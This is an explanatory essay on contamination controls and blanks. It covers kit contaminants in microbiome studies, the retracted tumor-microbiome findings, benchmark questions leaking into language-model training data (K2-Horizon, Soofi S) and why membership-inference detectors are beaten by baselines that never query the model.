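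A study of infants in a refugee camp on the border between Thailand and Burma had the same problem. Researchers swabbed deep in the noses of 20 children every month until the age of two. The bacteria seemed to form two communities, one in early life and one later. But the laboratory processed the swabs in chronological order using four lots of kits, so the children's age and the kit lot changed together. When Salter and colleagues removed the contaminants, the age pattern disappeared. Fresh extractions with another lot contained none of the contaminant species. Processing the swabs in random order, as they recommend, would have spread each lot's contaminants over all ages.

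### Bacteria in tumors

In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive microbial signature. They had searched for microbial DNA in 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large US collection of sequenced tumors, normal tissue and blood. Most of their machine-learning models were 95% to 100% accurate. Some worked on blood alone, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer. More than a dozen later studies reused the data.

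Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because some of the models relied on microbes that nobody had reported in humans, including species known only from extreme environments. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, they traced the results to two errors.

The first was that human DNA had been counted as bacterial. Poore and colleagues began with the reads that had not matched the human genome. That matching is imperfect, and in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked, it had left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads in each sample. Poore's team compared the leftover reads with a database of almost 60,000 microbial genomes. Many of these genomes were unfinished drafts, which sometimes contain scraps of human DNA labeled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so human reads could match only these mislabeled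 scraps, and the software counted those that did as bacterial. In bladder cancer, Poore and colleagues had found an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36 using a cleaner database.

To check this explanation, they took one bladder tumor and compared its leftover reads with every *Streptococcus* genome that was public in 2016. About 1.43 million pairs of reads matched, but 98.1% of the matching reads were human. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of matching pairs fell to 10,792.

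The second error came from normalization, a calculation meant to remove differences between sequencing centers. For example, the virus genus *Hepandensovirus* had no reads in any of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer. Normalization turned 71 of those zeros into exactly 3.078874655, while nearly all samples of other cancers received larger values. A model could recognize the cancer from that number alone. Gihawi and colleagues then assembled a table in which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with their normalized values and ran the original code on it. The models still identified the cancer types with a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%.

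Poore's team replied in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They said they had never given the normalization software the cancer type, and showed that within a single sequencing center, models trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalized counts. They found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases and objected that Gihawi and colleagues had never examined those databases. They attributed the lower read counts to a newer version of the human genome. When they repeated the work with cleaned data, they still found signatures specific to each cancer.

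The repeat with cleaned data is the strongest part of this reply. The 1% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because 1% of 60,000 is 600 genomes, and a few mislabeled sequence fragments can attract huge numbers of reads if the sample is nearly all human. The models' success on raw counts also doesn't explain how models could succeed on zeros.

The paper was retracted in June 2024. *Correction* (Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues, 2025), a notice attached to one of the studies that had cited it, attributes the retraction to Gihawi's criticisms. In *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, some of the critics later examined 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and found that the published counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. These errors do not mean that tumors are sterile. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals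 context-dependent reliability* (2026) dismisses many of the reported links as probable false leads but supports others. In its laboratory tests, the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster.

A reagent blank could have caught bacterial DNA from the kits, but probably neither of these two errors. Pure water contains hardly any human DNA, so matching it against the faulty database would have produced almost no mislabeled reads. The control for that error is a sample blank, which is human DNA without bacteria, matched against the same database. A researcher could approximate one on a computer by cutting a human reference genome into artificial reads and counting how many the software classifies as bacterial. The normalization error arose after the laboratory work was over, so no laboratory blank could have revealed it, but the table of zeros served the same purpose.

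### Why subtraction fails

Contamination from kits shows up in a blank, but microbiologists can't subtract it the way a chemist subtracts lead, partly because sequencing gives proportions rather than amounts. Laboratories try to load the same quantity of DNA from each sample into the sequencer, so a sample with very little DNA can yield almost as many reads as one with plenty.

Suppose a sample contains 900 gene copies from a real species A, plus 60 copies of B and 40 of C from the kit. The blank contains only the same 60 copies of B and 40 of C. In percentages, the sample is 90% A, 6% B and 4% C, while the blank is 60% B and 40% C. Subtracting the blank's percentages from the sample's leaves −54% B. Subtracting copies would give the right answer, but the laboratory would have to measure the total amount of DNA separately. Contaminants also shrink the share of everything else. In *Controlling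 for Contaminants in Low-Biomass 16S rRNA Gene Sequencing Experiments*, some contaminants in a diluted mixture of known bacteria ended up more abundant than the bacteria that belonged there.

Contaminants also vary from batch to batch. In Salter's dilution test, *Sphingomonas* was prominent at Birmingham and *Streptococcus* at Imperial College London, although both labs used the same type of kit. A blank processed with one batch may therefore be a poor control for a sample processed with another.

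Because of these difficulties, many laboratories delete every species that appears in a blank instead of subtracting. This can remove species that really were in the samples, because DNA can also get from the samples into the blanks. Laboratories often process samples in plastic plates with 96 wells, and material can get from one well into the next. In *Quantifying and Understanding Well-to-Well Contamination in Microbiome Research*, Minich and colleagues found more of this transfer with plate-based extraction and in samples with few bacteria. Their plates had 16 wells that each held a different species, 48 that all held the same species, and 32 blanks.

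Austin, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Contamination source modeling with SCRuB improves cancer phenotype prediction from microbiome data*, used these plates to test several ways of cleaning data. One well contained *E. coli*, which had leaked into nearby wells, including some of the blanks. Three existing methods removed it as a contaminant from every well, including the one where Minich and colleagues had put it. In simulations with low levels of leakage, the same three methods generally gave worse results than leaving the data uncleaned.

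### Estimating the contamination instead

One of the three was decontam, a widely used program. It flags a species that turns up more often in blanks than in samples, or one whose share rises as the total amount of DNA falls, which is the pattern Salter's dilutions had shown. *Simple statistical identification and removal of contaminant sequences in marker-gene and metagenomics data* applied decontam to those dilutions, where it identified over 50% of the contaminant reads in the single-gene data and over 80% of those in the shotgun data. It did better when it treated each batch separately. But decontam assumes that a species is either a contaminant or real, as *Much ado about nothing?*, a study of supposed brain bacteria, points out. A skin bacterium in a skin sample may be both, if some of it came from the technician.

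Austin and colleagues designed SCRuB to remove part of a species. It treats every sample as a mixture,

expected composition = *p* × true composition + (1 − *p*) × contamination

where *p* is the share of reads that really came from the sample. The true composition and *p* differ between samples, but the composition of the contamination is the same for the whole batch. SCRuB treats a blank as a mixture too, of the shared contamination and whatever leaked in from samples up to two wells away. The program knows none of these quantities at the start, so it finds them by repeated guessing:

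1. It makes a first guess at the contamination from the blanks, and subtracts that from each sample to get a first guess at its true composition.
2. For each species in each sample, it calculates the probability that a read is real. This is the real share divided by the real share plus the contaminating share. It does the same for the blanks, to work out which of their reads leaked in from neighbors.
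3. It divides the reads according to those probabilities and recalculates the compositions and mixing shares.
4. It goes back to step 2 and repeats until the estimates settle.

Suppose 80% of a sample's reads are real (*p* = 0.8), and a species makes up 10% of the true composition and 40% of the contamination. Real reads of that species are then 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 of all reads in the sample, and contaminating reads of it are 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. Because the two shares are equal, SCRuB keeps 100 reads if the sample has 200 of that species. Deleting the species would keep none of them, including the real ones, and ignoring the blank would keep all 200.

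SCRuB can make this split because contaminants from one source should arrive together and in similar proportions. If the blanks contain ten species and a sample has a lot of just one of them, that one probably came from the sample itself. This assumption would fail for a kit whose contaminants changed from tube to tube.

To test SCRuB, Austin and colleagues added eight bacterial species to a reagent and used it to process 28 human samples. SCRuB ranked all eight above every other species as likely contaminants, and the other methods did not. In simulations where half of the material in the blanks came from leakage, SCRuB did no better than leaving the data uncorrected. It can correct for leakage only if given each sample's well position, which laboratories don't always record. Without the positions it still runs, but it is less accurate when samples have leaked into the blanks.

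Some of the other evidence for SCRuB is weaker. Austin and colleagues also judged methods by how well a model could predict cancer from the cleaned data, and one of these tests used plasma data from Poore's later retracted paper. Two of SCRuB's developers also signed the reply to Gihawi. High accuracy can come from an artifact, as it did with the models trained on zeros, so accuracy alone is poor evidence that data are clean. A second test is more convincing because it used two hospitals, and an artifact of one would be less likely to help at the other. Models trained on melanoma samples from a Texas hospital had to predict how patients at a Dutch hospital responded to treatment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84 after SCRuB and between 0.50 and 0.64 after the other methods.

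### Where the blank goes in

Statistical methods that use blanks cannot help if a study ran none. *Blanking on blanks* (2025), a systematic review of research on insect bacteria, found that the vast majority of studies had not followed best practice for controlling contamination. The same year, Kelliher, Mirzayi and colleagues published new reporting guidelines in *STREAMS guidelines*, with input from 248 researchers in 28 countries. The guidelines cover microbiome studies of the environment, animals and plants, while human studies keep an older checklist, STORMS. Under the 67-item guidelines, authors should describe each negative control and the stage at which they used it, or justify having none. They should also report likely batch effects, how they normalized the data and which database versions they used, so a reader could at least look for errors like those in the tumor study.

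A blank misses any contamination that enters before the step where the blank starts. Salter and colleagues ran blanks of pure water that started at the PCR step. In the diluted *Salmonella* samples they found 63 groups of bacteria that were absent from all of these blanks, and concluded that they had probably come from the extraction kits, used one step earlier. A laboratory with only the PCR blanks could have mistaken all 63 groups for part of the original sample.

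Computational controls can fail in the same way. Sepich-Poore and colleagues shuffled the cancer labels or the counts as a negative control, and their models' accuracy dropped, as it should if the models had learned something real. But they appear to have shuffled after normalization. If normalization had tagged each cancer with its own number, shuffling would have separated the tags from the cancers, and accuracy would have dropped in that case too. A blank tests only the steps it passes through, so in any field it must be introduced before the suspected step.

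## K2-Horizon and a rephrased GPQA set: filtering test questions out of training data

A filter on the training data is the closest thing AI developers have to a clean room. Before training, they search the data for benchmark questions and remove the documents that contain them. Like NASA's ban on nylon, a filter keeps out only the contamination that people know to look for, and it doesn't show how much got in anyway. In 2026 two groups documented their training data openly enough for outsiders to judge how well filtering works. One group removed almost 100,000 documents, and the other trained its model on test questions by mistake.

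### Eight tokens in a row

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released six open models in 2026, and their technical report, *K2-Horizon*, describes the filter in some detail. The team adapted a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that looks for n-grams, which are runs of n tokens (words or pieces of words). It works like this:

1. The tool splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read.
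2. It cuts the question into overlapping runs of eight tokens. "Anna buys three boxes of twelve pencils and gives away five" has 11 words, so if each word is one token, it contains four 8-grams.
3. It turns each 8-gram into a number by hashing, a calculation that always gives the same number for the same text. It stores the numbers in an inverted index, which lists the benchmark items that contain each 8-gram.
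4. It moves through every training document token by token, hashes each 8-gram and looks it up in the index. This is far quicker than comparing every document with every benchmark item.
5. When it finds a match, it extends the match token by token to see how much of the item the document copies.
6. It scores the overlap. Rare n-grams count for more than common ones, so copying "three boxes of twelve pencils" matters more than copying "which of the following is most likely". Short items have to match more closely than long ones, and a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer.
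7. If the score is 0.85 or higher, it removes the whole document and logs the removal.

The original tool uses runs of five tokens. The K2 team chose eight so that a match would need a longer overlap. This should reduce false alarms, but it also makes the filter easier to evade. A single changed word breaks every 8-gram that contains it, so a copy with every eighth word changed produces no match.

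The team scanned all of its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. This protects the team's own scores, but anyone who tests a K2-Horizon model on one of the other benchmarks may be using questions that are still in its training data.

For most of the data, the filter found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. Two versions of the MMLU exam questions account for about 85% of the matches. Some documents look like copied lists of test questions rather than stray quotations. For example, 966 documents contained 5,218 matches with the arithmetic test GSM8K, an average of more than five each, and 32 documents contained 565 matches with a single reasoning task.

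The K2 team acknowledges that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions. This is a serious gap for this corpus because about 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic, and much of that text is rewritten from other sources. The team had language models turn solutions to math problems into study guides (566 billion tokens) and dialogues (1.5 trillion tokens). If a test question got into the source problems, a dialogue between two students could contain its numbers, method and answer without sharing eight consecutive tokens with it. Like a blank, the filter has to come before the suspected step, which here is the rewriting, because it would catch the question in the source problems but probably miss it in the finished dialogue.

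Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2023, when *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, by Shuo Yang and colleagues, showed that paraphrased or translated test questions could get past string matching. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on such questions scored about as well as GPT-4, then among the strongest models.

### A budget without an allowance

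The K2 team found the highest rate of contamination, 0.026% of documents, in its reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. The team reused conversations of this kind as pre-training text. The next highest rate, 0.017%, was in "pre-training behaviors", the team's term for synthetic texts that demonstrate skills such as planning or weighing evidence. Combining these rates with the sizes of the datasets gives a rough estimate of how much contamination came from each source.

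| Source | Documents | Share flagged | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT conversations | 32.2 million | 0.026% | about 8,400 |
| Synthetic data-science texts | 123 million | 0.017% | about 21,000 |
| All other sources with matches | billions | 0.01% or less in each | about 68,000 |

Matching the rates to datasets takes some inference. The 0.017% fits the data-science texts, one of four datasets that supplied about two thirds of the documents removed. It can't apply to all 1.1 billion behavior documents, because that would be about 187,000 documents, roughly twice the total the team flagged. The first row fits well too, since the team counts 8,462 flagged documents in the SFT reasoning data and an Arabic corpus combined.

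Unlike a laboratory's contamination budget, the table doesn't set a limit on how much contamination is acceptable. The OSIRIS-REx team started with how accurate the measurements had to be and worked back to a limit for each surface. Nobody has worked out how many contaminated documents a training set can contain before a score becomes misleading, and a share of documents is the wrong unit for such a limit. If 10,000 web pages quote the same MMLU question, they can affect one answer out of about 14,000. A single page that lists every question in a small benchmark, with the answers, can affect the whole score, even though the first leak involves 10,000 times as many documents.

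The rates also depend on the filter. Some other teams match runs of 5 or 13 tokens, and matching longer runs will find fewer leaks in the same data. Before Currie, detection limits in chemistry similarly depended on which definition a chemist used.

### A test set labeled "train"

Leaked test questions can change a model's score even when they make up a negligible share of its training data. Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters from a German consortium of research institutes and startups, trained on about 27 trillion tokens of mostly English and German text. According to the project's website, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, the consortium is testing the model with industrial partners and has not yet released it for general use. But the developers documented their training data source by source. In July 2026 a critic found that the data included lightly rephrased questions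 from GPQA Diamond and that the model had trained on them for ten epochs, or complete passes. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The discovery depended on the open data, because the model's answers alone would have shown only that it was good at GPQA.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the model's technical report, confirms the leak and explains how it happened. Many benchmarks have one part for training and another for testing, and developers often train on the first. The Soofi team deliberately put paraphrases of the training parts of 25 benchmarks, in English and German, into a dataset called QA-base. The report points to similar practices in two other open model families. But GPQA's evaluation questions were labelled "train", so they went into QA-base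 too. The mistake affected four benchmarks in all.

The second of the model's three training phases used about 6.3 trillion tokens, and QA-base made up about 0.05% of them. The GPQA questions were a tiny part of QA-base. If a rephrased question with its answer options takes 300 tokens, ten passes through one rephrasing of all 198 questions come to about 600,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of the phase's total.

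Soofi S scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but was trained on different data, scored 33.8%. The developers had attributed the difference mainly to the reasoning-heavy data in the second phase of training. Because the architecture was the same, the gain probably came from the training data, but that data included the leaked questions. A clean control would need the same architecture and the same training data without the leaked questions.

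The 9.6-point difference is also an imprecise measure of the inflation. It amounts to 19 questions out of 198. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.9. By Currie's rule, the critical level would be 1.645 × 4.9, or about 8 points, and the detection limit about 16. The difference is therefore just large enough to count as a detection. A leak that raised the score by 5 points would usually have gone undetected in this comparison.

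Suppose, though, that every question leaked and that the leak explains the whole difference. Without leakage the model would have scored 33.8% and missed the other 66.2%. The 9.6-point gain then means it recalled the answers to 9.6/66.2, or about one in seven, of the questions it would otherwise have missed. By the same rough formula, Mistral 7B recalled about four in five after Chai and colleagues fine-tuned it on exact copies of MMLU questions. Light rephrasing probably accounts for part of the gap between the two models, along with the trillions of other tokens that Soofi S was learning from at the same time.

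Droste and colleagues report that the GPQA score rose gradually, from 32.3 to 43.4. A sudden jump might have alerted the team, but ordinary learning also produces a gradual rise. Unlike Patterson with his zircon, the team had no independent figure to check the score against.

In response, the developers took GPQA out of their averages, along with a group of benchmarks they had called held-out. Soofi S had led Nemotron by 6.7 points on the English held-out group, which should have been the safer comparison, and by 1.8 points on the English average. In the revised report, the lead on the English average is 0.6 points.

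The team also introduced an n-gram screen. Whether it would have prevented this leak depends on when it runs. Almost any overlap filter would have found the GPQA questions before they were paraphrased, because they still had their original wording. After the paraphrasing, the screen might have caught the lightest rewordings but would have missed the German versions. A simpler safeguard would have been to check what the label "train" meant for each benchmark.

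### From documents to points

To find out what a leak is worth in points, a team can score its model again without the suspect questions. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, a report on a small model for robots and cars, did this for eight benchmarks. They searched the pre-training data for overlapping 5-grams and scored each candidate as

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

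The team counted a benchmark item as leaked if the score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5. A document that copies an entire question but none of its answer scores 0.75, just below the limit, although people reviewed borderline cases. To find paraphrases in the fine-tuning data, the team also converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for pairs whose embeddings were close. A language model and then a person checked these pairs. The team did not search the much larger pre-training data this way, so paraphrases there could have gone undetected.

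Without the flagged questions, the score on GSM8K fell from 78.6 to 76.9, which could mean that contamination had inflated it by 1.7 points. But the score on MBPP, a coding test, rose from 45.0 to 47.3, so the model did worse on the flagged problems than on the rest. Leakage should help a model, so the flagged coding problems were probably harder to begin with. If a difference in difficulty can move the MBPP score by 2.3 points, it could also explain the 1.7-point drop on GSM8K. The team concludes that contamination had a limited effect. The results are compatible with that, but they can't distinguish a small inflation from none.

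Retraining the model without the suspect documents is a better test, because the change goes through the whole procedure. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did both in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, which studies how much a model's scores depend on whether its training data use the same words as the test. For each document in a large web corpus, they calculated whether removing it would bring the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. They kept the best 20% and trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens of it. In a direct comparison, this model averaged 4.13 points higher on the seven benchmarks than one trained on a random selection.

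Leakage was an obvious suspect. If some of the selected documents contained test questions, they would match the test's vocabulary and raise the score at the same time. Kim and colleagues looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and the tests, and then checked the gain in two ways:

- They dropped the flagged test questions and scored the existing models again. The gain changed by at most 0.05 points, both here and in their other comparisons of this kind.
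- They removed the flagged training documents, selected the best 20% again and retrained. The gain fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points.

By the first check, which dropped flagged questions from the test, leakage contributed almost nothing. By the second, which removed flagged documents from the training data, it may have contributed as much as 0.73 points, or about 18% of the gain. A flagged document may help with other questions too, for instance if it explains the topic or contains a reworded version of another question. Only the second check removes those effects, but it also removes ordinary useful text. Chance may also account for part of the change, since repeated training runs of models this size typically differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The 0.73 points is therefore a rough estimate of what copied text could have added, and neither check covers paraphrases.

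The remaining 3.40 points may matter more in practice. They came from choosing documents that resemble the tests, even after the detected copies were removed. On four other benchmarks that the selection had not targeted, the average score stayed close to that of the random selection. So a developer can tune training data toward a benchmark, pass a filter that looks for copied strings, and still report a gain that mostly disappears on other tests.

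Few teams can afford to run this check on a full-sized model. Four of the K2-Horizon models were each pre-trained on about 22 trillion tokens, more than 300 times as many as the models in the retraining experiment. The K2 team needed only a scan to remove 88,625 documents, but it would have had to train a second model with those documents left in to learn how many points they would have added.

### Keeping the questions secret

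The makers of a benchmark can keep the questions private and run the test themselves, as an alternative to cleaning the training data. This closes all three routes into training data that the K2 team lists, since web pages, synthetic data and public datasets can only copy published material. It also protects against paraphrases, because nobody else has the original to paraphrase.

Keeping a test secret does not fully protect it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the organizers have to send it the questions and trust the developer not to keep them. A developer who can submit many versions of a model and keep the best one will also fit the test a little more closely each time, without seeing a question. Developers can also collect training data that resemble the test if its general subject and format are known.

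Some evidence suggests that keeping test sets private does not make benchmarks last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., ICML 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that private test sets saturate about as fast as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, often near the maximum, that their scores no longer show which is better.

Saturation on the private questions is not evidence that they leaked too, because scores also rise as models improve. A model that can solve every problem will get full marks on a test that nobody has seen. If improvement is the main cause, public and private tests will saturate at about the same time even if only the public ones leak.

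The arithmetic makes this more likely. Suppose a public and a private test are equally hard, and a model recalls the answers to 20% of the public questions it could not otherwise have solved. The table shows three successive models under this assumption.

| | Private score | Public score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Second model | 70 | 76 | 6 |
| Third model | 90 | 92 | 2 |

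The rate of recall stays constant, but the inflation shrinks as the models improve. When both tests are nearly saturated, their scores are almost the same. Equal saturation therefore shows neither that the private test leaked nor that the public test was clean. The comparison could also be skewed if the two groups of benchmarks differ in age, subject or difficulty. Testing for leakage requires comparing one model's accuracy on public and private questions that are otherwise alike, which is the purpose of a control bank.

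Secrecy also rules out the kind of check that exposed the problem with Soofi S, in which the critic compared published training data with published test questions. With a private test, the organizers hold the questions and the developer usually holds the training data, so no one can search the data for the questions unless one side agrees to share.

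## Membership inference: detectors beaten by baselines that never query the model

An auditor who cannot search a model's training data can use membership inference, which means deciding from the model's outputs whether a given text was in that data. Researchers first used it to check whether models reveal private data, and later applied it to copyrighted books and leaked test questions. Several detectors had good published results by 2024, but much of their apparent success turned out to come from how researchers had tested them.

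### How the detectors work

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. The loss on a text is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens, so a text that the model predicts well has a low loss. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the simplest detector labels a text "seen" if its loss is below a threshold.

Some texts, such as standard legal disclaimers, are so easy to predict that they will have a low loss even if that particular copy was never in the training data. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, a study of image models, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) explain that a single threshold therefore misclassifies easy unseen examples as seen.

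Min-K% Prob, a widely used detector, averages the loss over only the least likely k% of a text's tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, such as an odd name, but training on a text should have made even those words fairly likely. Suppose two texts have five tokens each and k is 40, so the detector uses the two least likely tokens in each.

| | Token probabilities | Average loss | Min-40% score |
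|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Text B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.98 | 2.30 |

A loss threshold could hardly separate these texts. Min-K% Prob gives text A a much lower score, so it would classify A as the one seen in training.

Another approach is to subtract a reference model's loss on the same text from the suspect model's loss. Suppose a proverb has a loss of 1.0 in the suspect model and 1.1 in the reference model, while an obscure exam question has losses of 2.0 and 2.9. The exam question is more suspicious because the gap between its losses is larger, even though the proverb has the lower loss in the suspect model. The reference model works like a blank for each text, because it shows what the reading would be without exposure.

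This works only if the reference model was not trained on the text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that most of the reference models they tried gave poor results. They point out that developers all collect text from the same web, so their training sets overlap. Chemists have the same difficulty measuring phthalates, because the blank material contains them too. Researchers who study small models avoid the overlap by training many reference models without the text, but that is far too expensive for a large language model.

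### Leaving out the model

To test a detector, researchers need some texts the model trained on and some it did not. They often report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They may also report what share of the training texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% or 5% of the unseen ones.

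Few developers set aside a random part of their data for testing membership inference, so researchers assembled the groups of seen and unseen texts afterwards, often by date. WikiMIA, a popular test set, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as seen and pages about events after the start of 2023 as unseen.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) in effect ran a procedural blank by keeping the texts, labels and scoring but leaving out the model. Their classifiers used only the texts, so their accuracy could not have come from memorization by a model. These classifiers beat the best published detector on all eight test sets the paper examined.

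| Test set | Seen texts | Unseen texts | Measure | Best detector | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia, before 2017 | Wikipedia, after start of 2023 | caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | books GPT-3 had memorized | books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | older Wikipedia articles | newer articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
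| Temporal arXiv | papers before July 2020 | papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | papers before March 2023 | papers from March 2023 | caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | papers from February 2023 | papers from March 2023 | caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | captions translated into English | caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
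| Gutenberg | books added before February 2019 | books added later | caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The baselines were very simple. For WikiMIA, a rule based on the latest date in each text caught 52.3% of the seen texts, more than the best detector. A classifier based on which words appear in the text caught 94.7%. For the arXiv papers, a rule that labeled a paper as training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later caught 10.6% of the seen papers, with no false positives.

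Clues remained even in some datasets whose two groups researchers had tried hard to match. Both groups in the Gutenberg set contained books from 1850 to 1910, but Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, had changed the web links at the top of its files from ".htm" to ".html", which helped reveal when it had added a book. Even without the formatting, the words alone let Das and colleagues catch 16.6%. In LAION-MI, the unseen captions came from a translation program that never produced certain characters found in ordinary web captions. Even a single month made a difference, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference template.

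The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because most of them learned from labeled examples of both groups, which a detector such as Min-K% Prob does not get. They also won by less than one percentage point on three of the test sets. The results show that high scores on these test sets are no evidence that a detector picks up anything other than dates, but they don't prove that the published detectors relied on dates. The study of infants in the refugee camp had the same flaw as these test sets, because the children's age and the kit lot changed together.

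### Detectors on matched texts

Duan and colleagues tested five detectors on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of texts called the Pile. The Pile has an official test portion that the models did not train on, which let the researchers match seen texts with unseen ones from the same collection. No detector reached an AUC of 0.6 in any subject area except computer code. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUCs on Wikipedia text were 0.516 for the loss threshold, 0.517 for Min-K% Prob and 0.579 for the reference model.

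They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles written from August 2023 onward. The model and the seen articles stayed the same, but the three AUCs rose to 0.680, 0.719 and 0.796. So a difference in dates alone could raise AUCs from near chance to respectable levels.

The detectors did poorly partly because language models are usually trained on most of their data only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. They did better on models trained on repeated data. Seen and unseen texts are also hard to tell apart because unseen documents contain many phrases that occur somewhere in the training data.

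This makes reworded test questions harder to find. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with words of similar meaning, then ran the loss detector with a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts. It flagged only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts, so it was less likely to flag them than texts the model had never seen. Such a detector might easily have missed the rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data.

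Later work mostly agrees. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) compared detectors across many settings and found that most did not significantly outperform baselines. *CheckMIABench* (2026) ran the blank first, using classifiers that never query a model. They found no signal distinguishing the Pile's two portions after cleaning. On those cleaned texts, no detector had an AUC significantly above 0.5 for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

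*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2024) argues that detection still works if the auditor tests many documents together. This suits benchmarks, which contain hundreds or thousands of questions. Suppose that seen texts score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than unseen ones, which gives an AUC of only about 0.53. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the average scores would differ by about 2.2 standard errors, and with 10,000 of each, by about 7. But a difference in style that shifted scores by the same amount would produce the same result. Averaging reduces random error but not bias, so a good blank is more important when texts are pooled.

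### Why the false-positive rate is out of reach

A detector may flag an exam question because the model's loss on it is unusually low. The false-positive rate is the chance that the detector would have flagged the same question if the model had not trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can measure this rate for a commercial model. An auditor would need to know the rest of the training data and the training procedure, and to train the model repeatedly without the question, which is far too expensive.

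Researchers usually estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on other texts that the model cannot have seen and counting the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an extreme example, in which one text, by luck, gets a low loss in half of all training runs that leave it out, while every other unseen text always gets a high loss. The detector flags none of the other texts, so the estimated false-positive rate is zero, although the true rate for this text is one half.

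The other texts may also differ in date or style. One remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, the point at which its training data ends. But the developer may have last visited a website long before that date, in which case neither group of texts from that site was in the training data. Some developers also add newer material after the official cutoff.

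Another proposal is to compare a published text with earlier drafts that the author kept private. But final versions tend to differ from drafts, and publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the real text a lower loss than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has so much about Harry Potter. A famous benchmark has a similar problem, since papers and forum posts describe its topics and format.

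For a valid false-positive rate, the owner has to draw the text at random from a set of alternatives that could equally have been published, and the choice must not influence anything else in the training data. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article. There are a billion possible numbers, and a model that did not train on the article has no information about which one the publisher drew. The chance that the real number is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss is then at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. In general,

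false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of alternatives and k is the worst rank that still counts as a detection. The proof is short. In any model, at most k of the N alternatives can have the k lowest losses, so a random draw hits one of them with a probability of at most k/N. This holds even for an odd model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw.

Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound. The first is a canary such as the random number, ideally hidden where only web crawlers will find it, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

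The second is a watermark. The owner secretly divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, then writes the text with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text will also favor green words. In one example, a passage had 28 green words where about 9 would be normal. A count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion.

The third is extraction, in which the auditor gets the model to write out a long passage word for word. If all plausible continuations are about equally likely, the false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of those continuations. That assumption is a simplification, but the rule would explain the doubtful matches on WinoGrande's paired sentences, since a model given one sentence of a pair has very few plausible ways to write the other.

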